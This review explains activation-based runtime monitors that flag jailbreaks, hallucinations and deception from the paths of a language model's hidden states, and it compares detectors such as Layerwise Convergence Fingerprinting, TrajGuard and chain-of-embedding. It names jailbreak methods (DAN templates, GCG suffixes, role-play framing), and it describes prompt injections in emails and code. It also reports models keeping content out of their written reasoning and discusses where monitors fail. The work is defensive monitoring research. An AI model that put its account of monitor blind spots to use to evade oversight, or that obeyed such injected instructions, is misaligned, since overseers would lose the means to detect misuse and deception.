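# Detecting Jailbreaks, Hallucinations and Deception from the Path of a Language Model's Hidden States

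## Hidden states, probes and the task of a runtime monitor

A large language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which whoever runs the model can record. A runtime monitor built on activations is a second, much smaller program that examines these numbers while the model works and raises an alarm when they resemble those recorded in earlier cases of misbehaviour. Google already uses such monitors to detect requests to its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them.

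Such monitors usually judge a model by the position of its activations. A newer proposal is to use the path the activations take as the model computes. Researchers have tried using it to detect jailbreaks (where a user tricks a model past its safety training), hallucinations (where the model states something false as fact) and deception.

### From tokens to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built as a stack of layers. The model first looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token in the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that many of these experiments use, each vector has 4,096 entries and the stack has 32 layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, and a small network then processes the result.

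The layer does not overwrite the vector. It computes an update and adds it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after $\ell$ layers and $f_\ell$ is everything the next layer computes. The formula omits the earlier tokens, which attention also depends on. If vectors had two entries instead of 4,096, a token's vector might start at (1, 0). The first layer adds (0.5, 1), which gives (1.5, 1), and the second adds (0, −2), which gives (1.5, −1). After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

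A hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. A prompt of 100 tokens in a 32-layer model produces 3,200 hidden states, which form a grid of tokens by layers. A layer-wise trajectory follows a single token from the first layer to the last, while a token-wise trajectory stays at one layer and moves from token to token as the model reads or writes. In both cases, the difference between two successive hidden states is called a displacement, and its length is the speed.

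A layer-wise trajectory has a fixed number of steps, and each step is exactly what one layer added to the hidden state. A token-wise trajectory grows with the text, and its steps are differences between the hidden states of neighbouring tokens, not updates computed by a layer. Because each token starts from its own vector, part of any difference between neighbours is simply that they are different words.

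### What counts as a jailbreak, a hallucination or a lie

Researchers train and grade detectors on labelled examples, so a detector can be no better defined than its labels.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to obtain something that the model's developer trained it to refuse, for instance by presenting a request for malware as part of a short story. The prompt itself can contain the evidence, so a monitor may act before the model answers. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) takes this approach, using prompts labelled safe or unsafe. But an unsafe prompt need not contain any trick, and the model may refuse a jailbreak anyway. Determining whether an attack succeeded requires reading the answer. Harmful prompts can also be hard to tell from harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test partly because harmful requests in that field look so much like those that network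 defenders make in their ordinary work.

Hallucinations are harder to label, since the same wrong answer can have different causes in different models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe them as plausible but incorrect statements that a model makes by guessing when it is uncertain, but this covers only some cases. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, asked a model each quiz question six times. They counted the model as knowing the answer if it was right every time and as lacking the knowledge if it was never right. They then changed the wording around the questions the model knew. Across three models, between 4% and 24% of these questions now got a wrong answer, and errors occurred even when the added wording only asked for factual, precise answers. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025)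 isolates the errors of this kind that a model makes with high certainty, which a detector of uncertainty would presumably miss.

Simhi and colleagues also found that different models fail on different questions. Labels made for one model are therefore partly wrong for another, so any detector that uses hidden states needs labels made for the model it monitors.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter definition of hallucination that covers only *confident* errors, so a wrong answer such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912" does not count. They call a confident error a confabulation if no rewording of the question, without added hints, recovers the right answer. The label depends on how many rewordings one tries, though it settles after about ten. When they regraded 14 published methods using these definitions, the detectors flagged openly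 uncertain answers more often than confident errors. This is a problem because a reader can spot a hedged answer without a detector. For confabulations, internal signals were more informative than anything in the output, which is some encouragement for people who look inside models.

Labels for deception are the least reliable. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term strategic deception for a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Lying is a broader category that covers any case where the model says the opposite of what it believes. An honest mistake is neither. To label a statement a lie, a researcher therefore needs evidence of what the model represents as true, and usually has to infer it from what the model says in another context.

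Smith and colleagues show how easily that inference fails. When they told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, Alibaba's rival model, it said it was Qwen, and they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. They concluded that the instruction had changed the model's belief, in which case the statement was not a lie. In another test, a prompt from a published benchmark told the model to play a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture. The benchmark would score that reply as dishonest, but it reads like fiction the model was asked to write. Other researchers have trained models to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. These models may have learned a reflex without any aim of misleading Alice.

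Experiments on lying still have some value, but a detector that scores high on a "deception" dataset may be detecting role-play, or obedience to an instruction to argue for something false.

### The static probe

The standard tool for reading hidden states is the linear probe, and any detector based on movement has to beat it. The probe takes one hidden state $h$ and computes a score:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

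The probe computes a score by multiplying each entry of the hidden state $h$ by a weight, summing the products and adding a constant $b$. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far $h$ lies along it. Such a probe is static because its score does not depend on the path that led to $h$.

To train the probe, researchers run the model on labelled examples, save the hidden states and search for the $w$ and $b$ that best separate the two groups. The usual method, logistic regression, converts the score into a probability that the case is bad. The penalty for each example, called the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. For instance, a score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88, so the penalty is 0.13 if the case is bad and 2.13 if it is harmless. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until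 the average penalty stops falling, and leaves the language model unchanged.

A probe's designer still has to choose which hidden states to read. Sim and Park's single-layer baselines use the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. Kramár and colleagues read a layer in the middle of the model, and their simplest probe averages the scores of all the tokens, a form of pooling. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked models to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then trained probes on the hidden state at the final position to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked about two thirds of the way up and then declined slightly. The best probes exceeded 90%. The researchers concede that a wrong argument written on request may not be true deception, so the labelling problem applies here too.

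A monitor turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. Developers set the threshold using validation data (examples kept out of training), based on which mistakes they most want to avoid. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted combination of missed attacks and false alarms, giving the most weight to false alarms on benign traffic.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a probe gives four jailbreak prompts the scores 9, 7, 6 and 3, and five harmless prompts the scores 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0. There are 20 ways to pair a jailbreak with a harmless prompt. The 9 is higher than all five harmless scores, the 7 and the 6 are each higher than four, and the 3 is higher than three, so the jailbreak has the higher score in 16 of the 20 pairs. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is that fraction, 0.80. A detector that guessed would get 0.5, and a perfect one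 would get 1.0.

The AUROC of 0.80 does not depend on a threshold, but the true-positive and false-positive rates do. At a threshold of 5, the probe flags three of the four jailbreaks (a true-positive rate of 75%) and one of the five harmless prompts (a false-positive rate of 20%). Avoiding false alarms on these prompts requires a threshold above 8, which lowers the true-positive rate to 25%.

Harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks in most services, so it is often useful to measure what share of attacks a detector catches at a false-positive rate of a few per cent. Detectors with similar AUROCs can differ greatly on this measure. On Sim and Park's prompts, their multi-layer probe beat the best single-layer probe by only 0.014 in AUROC, but at a false-positive rate of 3% it caught 7.9 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts.

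### What the job demands at run time

A runtime monitor has to detect problems in time for someone or something to act, so a good score on saved examples is not enough. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes detection as the trigger for automatic safeguards or human review. For jailbreaks, the monitor may have to decide before the model answers. Hallucinations and lies mostly develop in the answer itself, so the monitor has to judge them from partial evidence while the model is still writing.

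The monitor also has to be cheap. Kramár and colleagues estimate that having a second language model read every conversation could double the cost of the service if the second model is as capable as the first. Probes use hidden states that the model already computes when it runs. Kramár and colleagues' best probes performed comparably to language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

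The hardest requirement for a monitor is to work on inputs unlike its training data. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. New probe designs handled the longer prompts, but jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained only partly solved. Testing a trajectory detector on a random split of the dataset it was trained on does not show whether it meets this requirement.

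Many models write out their reasoning, the chain of thought, in plain language, and for several years reading it has been one of the main ways to oversee them. This method is becoming less dependable, which is a reason to look at hidden states. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a technical report published by AISI in December 2026, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at keeping specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled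 to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly forecasts, from the training side, that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. It names activations as another place to look. These results are a reason to want internal monitors, but not evidence that they work.

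### The hypothesis

*Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring how hidden states change between layers. A hidden state carries a lot of information that persists from layer to layer, such as which word the token is, and a static probe may rely on it. The paper argues that subtracting each layer's hidden state from the next cancels much of this information and leaves what the model is actively computing. *Representations in Motion* (2026) offers some support from experiments on lying, in which different conditions traced distinct average paths through the layers. A classifier of those paths also transferred between explicit and implicit lying, with accuracy above chance but lower than within one setting.

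Displacements are differences between hidden states, so they contain no information that the full set of hidden states lacks. For linear probes, any weighted sum of displacements is also a weighted sum of hidden states. Displacements can, however, add information to a single hidden state. Two prompts can reach nearly the same state by different paths, and a probe that uses only that state cannot tell them apart. But a detector that uses the path also receives input from more layers or tokens than a single-state probe does, and it could perform better for that reason alone.

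The hypothesis to test is that the path of the hidden states contains usable evidence of jailbreaks, hallucinations and lies that a snapshot misses. Under this hypothesis, a detector that uses how the states change should outperform a static probe with the same layers, tokens and labels.

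## How a path of activations is turned into numbers

In Llama 3.1 8B, the path of a single token through 32 layers contains more than 130,000 numbers. Most trajectory detectors reduce the path to a few features, such as its length or how sharply it turns, and then apply a classifier or a threshold to those features. The choice of features matters because some that seem to measure motion actually measure position.

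### The features

In a toy model with three layers and hidden states of two entries, path A goes through (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), while path B goes through (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 0). They start and end at the same points, but B makes a detour. In the table, $h_0$ is the vector entering the first layer, $h_L$ is the vector leaving the last layer, $\bar h$ is the average of all the states on the path, and double bars mean the length of a vector.

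| Feature | Formula | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | $d_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$ | (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 1), (1, 0), (1, −1) |
| Speed | $v_\ell = \lVert d_\ell \rVert$ | 1, 1, 1 | 1.41, 1, 1.41 |
| Acceleration | $a_\ell = v_\ell - v_{\ell-1}$ | 0, 0 | −0.41, 0.41 |
| Turning angle | $\theta_\ell = \arccos\left(\frac{d_{\ell-1} \cdot d_\ell}{v_{\ell-1}\, v_\ell}\right)$ | 0°, 0° | 45°, 45° |
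| Path length | $S = \sum_\ell v_\ell$ | 3 | 3.83 |
| Directness | $\lVert h_L - h_0 \rVert / S$ | 1 | 0.78 |
| Spread | $\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_\ell \lVert h_\ell - \bar h \rVert^2$ | 1.25 | 1.50 |

The same formulas work for a token-wise trajectory if the steps run from token to token.

Researchers don't use these names consistently, so two papers that both report acceleration may have measured different things. Damirchi and colleagues define acceleration as in the table, and call the cosine of the turning angle "directional curvature". This cosine is 1 for a straight path and falls as the path bends. *The Geometry of Truth* (Mir, 2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, calls the same cosine "directional acceleration".

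Unlike the other measures, spread doesn't depend on the order of the states. Shuffling the layers changes the path length but not the spread. *D-Score* (2026) applies a related measure to the hidden states of successive tokens at one layer. It estimates the number of directions in which the states extend appreciably, on the theory that hallucinated text pushes them in extra, conflicting directions. Path A lies along a line, so its count is 1, whereas path B extends in two directions.

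The remaining two features compare a path with something outside it. To measure drift towards a reference region, a researcher first needs a region. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, a jailbreak detector, build two of them from the hidden states of 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. For each group $C$ they estimate a centre $\mu_C$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_C$, which records how much the group varies in each direction. They then score a new hidden state:

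$$r(h) = D_{\text{benign}}^2(h) - D_{\text{harmful}}^2(h), \qquad D_C^2(h) = (h-\mu_C)^\top \Sigma_C^{-1} (h-\mu_C)$$

$D_C$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which scales the distance from a group's centre by the group's standard deviation in each direction. A gap of 2 counts as 4 in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.5, and as 1 where it is 2. The score $r$ depends only on where the state is, and rises as the state gets closer to the harmful group relative to the benign one. Drift is the change in $r$ along the path.

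The simplest measure of divergence between two paths is the distance between them at each layer, which for A and B is 0, 1, 1, 0. This requires paths with the same number of steps, and conversations rarely have that. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, match points by the share of the path length already covered. At its second state, path B is 37% of the way along and path A is 33%. They then compare whole groups of paths at matched points, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' distributions of a feature:

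$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. With logarithms to base 2, JS is 0 if the two groups have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap. Lin and colleagues compare the angle between each step and the direction pointing straight away from benign activations, so an angle under 90° means the path is moving away from them. Because the method needs groups of paths, it can rank models by safety (they tried it on more than 40), but it can't flag a single prompt.

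### Chain-of-embedding

The layer-wise use of length and angle goes back at least to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*. They wanted to estimate whether a model's answer was correct without any labelled examples. At each layer they averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in the answer, which gave one path per answer (the "chain of embedding"), and computed two features:

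$$\text{Mag} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \frac{\lVert h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell \rVert}{\lVert h_L - h_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{Ang} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \frac{\angle(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1})}{\angle(h_0, h_L)}$$

Mag is the path length divided by both the net distance and the number of layers, so it is the inverse of directness up to a constant factor. Mag is 0.33 for path A and 0.43 for path B.

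Ang uses the angle between successive hidden states as seen from the origin, which is easy to confuse with the turning angle between successive displacements. Ang therefore depends partly on where the path is. Shifting all of path B ten units to the right leaves its turning angles at 45° but reduces the angle between its second and third states from 18° to 0.4°.

Wang and colleagues found that correct answers from Qwen2-7B-Instruct had a higher Mag and a lower Ang than incorrect ones. They had expected correct answers to take a longer route, by analogy with slow, deliberate thinking in humans. They combined the features in two ways. One subtracts the angle from the length at each step, and the other treats each step's length and angle as an arrow in a plane and averages the arrows. Across seven models, the arrow version reached an average AUROC of 0.75 on mathematics, compared with 0.66 for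 the best of ten other methods that need no labels. On reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension, the better of the two versions reached only 0.64 to 0.67 but still beat the other methods.

The subtraction version was fragile. With Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics, its AUROC was 0.38, worse than guessing, while length alone reached 0.75. None of the ten alternatives was a trained probe, because the aim was to avoid labels. The results therefore show that the path contains some information about correctness, but not that a snapshot lacks it.

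It is also unclear whether an indirect path suggests a correct answer or an incorrect one. Mir proposes that factual statements follow smooth, convergent paths while hallucinations oscillate, which is roughly the reverse of the finding that correct answers take the less direct route. The two papers prepare their paths differently, so they could both be right. If so, any new setting would need labelled examples to show what an indirect path means there.

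Damirchi and colleagues tested speed, acceleration, curvature and path length on several benchmarks as rules for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Speed did best in Llama 3.1 8B, but no single feature consistently matched the accuracy of picking the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The results for Qwen2.5-14B were even less consistent.

### What displacements can add

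A probe at the last layer can't separate paths A and B, because they end at the same point. Path length and directness can, but so can an ordinary static probe at the second or third state, where the second entry is 0 on path A and 1 on path B. So the example doesn't show that motion contains something position lacks.

The same thing happens in general for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier receives every displacement along a path and gives displacement $d_\ell$ the weights $u_\ell$. Its score is

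$$s = b + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} u_\ell \cdot (h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell)$$

Each hidden state between the first and the last appears twice in this sum, once as the end of a step and once as the start of the next. Collecting the terms gives

$$s = b - u_0 \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} (u_{\ell-1} - u_\ell) \cdot h_\ell + u_{L-1} \cdot h_L$$

A linear classifier on displacements is also a linear classifier on the stacked hidden states, which are all the layers' vectors joined into one long vector. A multi-layer static probe with unrestricted weights can therefore do anything that this classifier can.

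The reverse is false, because the weights on the hidden states in the second formula always add up to zero across layers. The displacement version therefore can't use anything that stays constant along the path, which makes it strictly weaker unless the detector also receives one of the original states.

A similar collapse affects detectors that first convert each hidden state into a score $m_\ell$ and then track how the score changes. The changes sum to

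$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} (m_{\ell+1} - m_\ell) = m_L - m_1$$

so the average change is only the end minus the start, divided by the number of steps. Sim and Park accordingly count average drift as a feature of position. Adding up only the downward changes avoids the collapse. The scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and the scores 1, 3, 2, 4 have the same average change, but only the latter ever fall.

Nonlinear features such as lengths, angles and counts can separate groups that a linear classifier cannot. Suppose that harmless prompts follow either path B or its mirror image through (1, −1) and (2, −1). Jailbreaks start and end at the same points but cross over in the middle, through (1, 1) and (2, −1) or through (1, −1) and (2, 1). The two groups occupy the same points at every layer, so no probe of a single layer can separate them, linear or otherwise. A linear classifier on all the layers also fails, because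 the two harmless paths average out to path A and so do the two jailbreak paths. Path length does separate them, at 3.83 for the harmless prompts and 5.06 for the jailbreaks. A nonlinear classifier on the stacked states could do the same, but it would have to learn the feature from examples.

Normalisation can also add power when it divides by a property of the path itself, as directness does, because this makes the feature nonlinear in the hidden states. If a researcher instead rescales each displacement using averages and standard deviations from the training set, a linear classifier on the result is still linear in the hidden states, and the derivation above applies.

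The last possible advantage is in training. A classifier with fewer ways to fit the data may need fewer examples. If a word's contribution to the hidden state is constant, a classifier that can't use constant information also can't learn to treat that word as a sign of danger. Training also usually penalises large weights. The same scoring rule has different weights when written in terms of displacements, so this penalty can lead to a different rule even when both versions could express the same one.

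*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the angle between what each layer adds and what is already in the hidden state. In Llama 3.1 70B, most layers in the first half add vectors that point partly against the existing state, partly erasing it. From around the middle, the layers start to strengthen what is there. Displacements in both halves therefore include some of the old content, with its sign flipped in the first half. This weakens but doesn't refute the argument that subtraction leaves only new computation.

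An experiment can test for the training advantage directly by giving one probe the differences and an otherwise identical probe the states. *PARALLAX* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, includes such a control. Its main version uses the differences between every pair of four upper layers, while the control concatenates the layers' averaged hidden states. Four layers give six differences, but any three that link all the layers determine the other three, which therefore add no information.

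### Why raw speed misleads

The speed of a path at one layer is hard to interpret without knowing what speed is normal there. A step of length 10 is a big change to a hidden state of length 20 but a small one to a state of length 200, and the state usually gets longer with depth because each layer adds to it. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes growth of several orders of magnitude from the input vectors to the final layers as common.

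Dividing each step by the length of the current state helps, but the result still varies strongly across layers for reasons unrelated to misbehaviour. On ten ordinary school mathematics problems, Csordás and colleagues found that this relative speed was fairly steady through the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. A detector therefore has to measure how a prompt departs from this pattern.

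A further problem is that a few entries of the hidden state can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical one. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) describes these entries, known as massive activations, as concentrated at one token, typically the first, and nearly constant whatever the text. A token-wise path that includes that token may consist mostly of one very large step away from it. Deleting a fixed list of dimensions won't work across models. The paper compared three copies of a small model trained from different random starting points, and the three largest dimensions differed from copy to copy.

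Large entries also affect the model's computation less than their size suggests. Each layer rescales its input before using it, so its computation depends much more on the hidden state's direction than on its length. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that massive activations can account for most of a state's length but little of the variation between inputs.

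Suppose a displacement is normally (1000, 1), with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and a new prompt produces (1000, 2). The second entry is ten standard deviations above its usual value, but the raw speed rises only from 1000.0005 to 1000.002, a change too small to detect against the speed's normal variation of about 10. Subtracting each entry's usual value and dividing by its standard deviation gives (0, 10), so the speed now reflects the unusual entry.

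Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, build their detector on this kind of scaling. They record the displacements of the last prompt token for 200 harmless examples and compute each entry's mean $\mu_\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ at each layer. A new prompt then gets one anomaly score per layer:

$$s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{d_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\rVert$$

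This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between entries, since 200 examples are too few to determine the correlations among 4,096 entries. Typical values of $s_\ell$ still differ between layers, so Min and colleagues also standardise each layer's score by subtracting its mean over the harmless examples and dividing by its standard deviation. This gives one number per layer, or 32 for Llama 3 8B. They combine these numbers into a second Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between layers. They estimate those correlations using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard method that stabilises noisy estimates by pulling them towards a simpler pattern.

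The drawback is that the 200 examples alone define "normal". Min and colleagues found that a general set of instructions did not work as a reference for email or programming questions, where they needed examples from the same domain. They also note that their score responds to a shift away from normal but not to greater dispersion, and they expect that detecting hallucinations will require measuring dispersion.

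Other kinds of normalisation solve only part of the problem. Mir passes each layer's averaged state through a small trained network and scales the result to length 1 before computing speed, which removes any growth in size. For vectors of length 1, speed equals $2\sin(\phi/2)$, where $\phi$ is the angle between successive vectors, so it is the same kind of quantity as the angle in chain-of-embedding. Applied to raw hidden states, this scaling would not stop a few huge entries from dominating, because they would still determine the vector's direction. In the example above, the angle between (1000, 1) and (1000, 2) is less than a tenth of a degree.

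Per-layer scaling also works without motion. Replacing $d_\ell$ with $h_\ell$ in the same formula produces a static anomaly score. If a scaled displacement detector beats an unscaled probe, the improvement may therefore come from the scaling.

### Motion, smoothed position and learned sequences

Researchers use the word "trajectory" for detectors that work in different ways. Some, like chain-of-embedding and the detector of Min and colleagues, compute how far or in what direction the hidden state moved between layers. Adding the same vector to every state on the path would not change displacements, speeds or turning angles.

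Other detectors smooth a position score over time. Liu and colleagues compute $r$ for each new token at eight layers. They average it over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the layers. The resulting value $\bar r_t$ feeds a moving average,

$$p_t = \alpha \bar r_t + (1-\alpha)\, p_{t-1}$$

and the detector reacts when $p_t$ is at or above a threshold for three steps in a row. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 and a threshold of 3, for example, a single spike of 10 gives 5, 2.5, 1.25 and no alarm. A steady 4 gives 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and raises one at the fourth step. This is a sensible way to ignore noise, but no step computes a displacement. The detector determines that the hidden states have been in a bad region for a while, and how they got there makes little difference.

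Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, combine a position score with features of its movement. They run a trained probe at every token of a model's written reasoning to produce a probe trajectory, a curve of probabilities that the final answer will be harmful or wrong. When the probe used only the current token, its output jumped by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. To steady it, they keep the largest value so far in each dimension of the probe's internal representation:

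$$z_t^{\max} = \max_{1 \le i \le t} z_i$$

They extract six groups of features from the resulting curve: overall statistics such as the mean and variance, trends and reversals, differences between the early, middle and late thirds of the reasoning, volatility where the prompt ends and the reasoning begins, sustained peaks, and the positions of the maxima. Features such as the mean and slope describe the position and motion of the probe's score, so they miss any movement of the hidden states that leaves the score unchanged. Sim and Park, whose layer-wise features have the same limitation, found that position accounted for nearly all of the performance.

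Learned sequence models do not use hand-made features. Damirchi and colleagues join the displacements of every token at every layer into one long sequence and use it to train an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a small neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. The displacements retain the direction of every step, which speed and path length do not.

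It is hard to know what such a network has learned. A token's displacements up to layer $\ell$ sum to $h_\ell - h_0$, so a network that keeps a running summary could in principle reconstruct the hidden state's position relative to its starting point and classify that. It could also ignore the order of the displacements and respond to a single revealing one. To attribute the network's success to motion, researchers would have to train the same network on the hidden states, and separately on the displacements in scrambled order, and find that it did worse both times.

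## Detecting jailbreaks from a prompt's path through the layers

A monitor can examine the last prompt token's path through the layers before the model generates any output. Researchers published three such detectors in 2026, presented each as an analysis of how signals develop through the layers, and reported high detection rates for all three. But only Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting measures how the hidden state moves, while Manifold Trajectory Kinetics and Sentinel measure its position at several layers.

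### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting is the detector of Min and colleagues described in the previous section. It gives each layer a standardised score for how unusual the last prompt token's displacement is there, compared with 200 harmless examples, and combines these scores $z$ into a single number:

$$D = \sqrt{z^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} z}$$

Here $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance of the layer scores after Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. Suppose a model has only two layers, and their scores have a correlation of 0.9 on harmless prompts. A prompt that scores 2 at both layers gets $D$ = 2.05. One that scores 2 at the first layer and −2 at the second gets 8.94, because scores that normally rise together have moved in opposite directions. Min and colleagues argue that an anomaly spread over correlated layers produces a high $D$ even if no single layer stands out.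 This is true of an anomaly that breaks the usual correlation, but the formula gives less weight to one that raises the scores of correlated layers together. Flipping the sign of every score also leaves $D$ unchanged, so a prompt can be flagged because its displacements are unusually close to average.

To set the threshold, Min and colleagues score each of the 200 examples with a covariance estimated from the other 199, because including an example in the estimate would make it look less unusual. They choose the threshold that 10% of these scores exceed. If a new prompt's score exceeds it, the system returns a fixed message instead of the model's answer. The check adds less than 0.1% to the running time.

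The jailbreak tests used four unmodified models and three kinds of attack. The first consists of 200 harmful requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, each followed by gibberish that the GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) algorithm optimised to make a model comply. The second consists of 50 prompts using the DAN ("do anything now") template, which tells the model to play an AI without restrictions. The third consists of 50 prompts that ask for the forbidden content as a creative exercise. As a control, Min and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak.

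| Model | Harmless prompts flagged | DAN | Softer role-play | Optimised suffix | Harmful request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13% | 92% | 62% | 65.5% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.5% | 100% | 100% | 84.5% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17% | 100% | 94% | 99% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 22% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 92% |

The false-positive rates are all above the intended 10%. Min and colleagues attribute this to random variation in a sample of 200, but random variation should sometimes make a rate too low, and their average rates for backdoors and prompt injections were also too high. The leave-one-out step may be the cause, because it re-estimates only the covariance between layers. The means and standard deviations of the displacements still come from all 200 examples, including the one being scored, which makes the calibration scores slightly too small.

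On Llama 3 8B, the detector flagged nearly all the DAN prompts, but it flagged plain harmful requests only about twice as often as harmless prompts. On that model, it evidently responds much more to the DAN wrapping than to the request inside. On Qwen2.5 14B, it flagged most plain harmful requests. Part of that increase comes from a threshold that also flags more harmless prompts, but the AUROC for plain harmful requests also rose, from 0.65 to 0.94.

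The experiment lacks the opposite control, a harmless request inside a jailbreak template. Many people ask chatbots to play a character for innocent reasons. Without this control, we can't tell whether the method detects attacks or just unusual prompts. It may be the latter, since harmless instructions did not work as a reference for harmless emails or programming questions. Even harmless prompts on similar topics would help. JailbreakBench's harmless prompts reduced the separation in a related detector, described in *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026).

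### Prompt injections and the problem of odd text

The same question arises with prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in material the model has to process, such as an email. Min and colleagues took 100 questions about emails and 100 about computer code, and made two altered versions of each, one with an inserted instruction in words and the other with malicious code. They calibrated the detector on clean examples from the same domain.

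It flagged every inserted text instruction, on all four models and in both domains, with false-positive rates of 13% to 19%. It also flagged all the code inserted into emails. Code inserted among other code was harder to detect. The detection rate was 43% on Llama 3 8B, 88% on Qwen2.5 7B, 91% on Gemma 2 9B and 100% on Qwen2.5 14B.

Two examples from the paper show the difference on Llama 3 8B. For an email about a payment, $D$ was 3.52, under the threshold of 5.15. Inserting an instruction to answer in cipher raised $D$ to 19.02. For a question about a programming error, $D$ was 4.24, under the threshold of 5.57. Inserting a command that would give an outsider control of the machine lowered $D$ to 3.65, so by this measure the malicious version looked more normal than the original.

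Longer insertions produced smaller increases in every model and domain, so length doesn't explain the high scores. The strangeness of the inserted text might. In the paper's examples, the inserted instructions begin with a bracketed label marking them as instructions to the assistant, which would be strange in any email. Min and colleagues did not report a test with harmless but equally strange insertions. They acknowledge that the detector relies partly on how much the inserted code contrasts with its surroundings, and they limit their claim to fixed attack templates.

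### How labelled examples change the result

A detector calibrated only on harmless prompts doesn't require anyone to collect attacks in advance. To find out how much worse a detector performs without them, Min and colleagues compared theirs with LLMScan (Mengdi Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which learns from labelled attacks.

LLMScan skips each of the model's layers in turn and records how the scores for the first word of the answer change. It also replaces each token of the prompt with a dummy and records the change in attention at the last position. A small neural network learns to use these measurements to separate attacks from harmless prompts. Min and colleagues trained a separate network for every combination of model and attack, using 70% of the prompts for training and 30% for testing.

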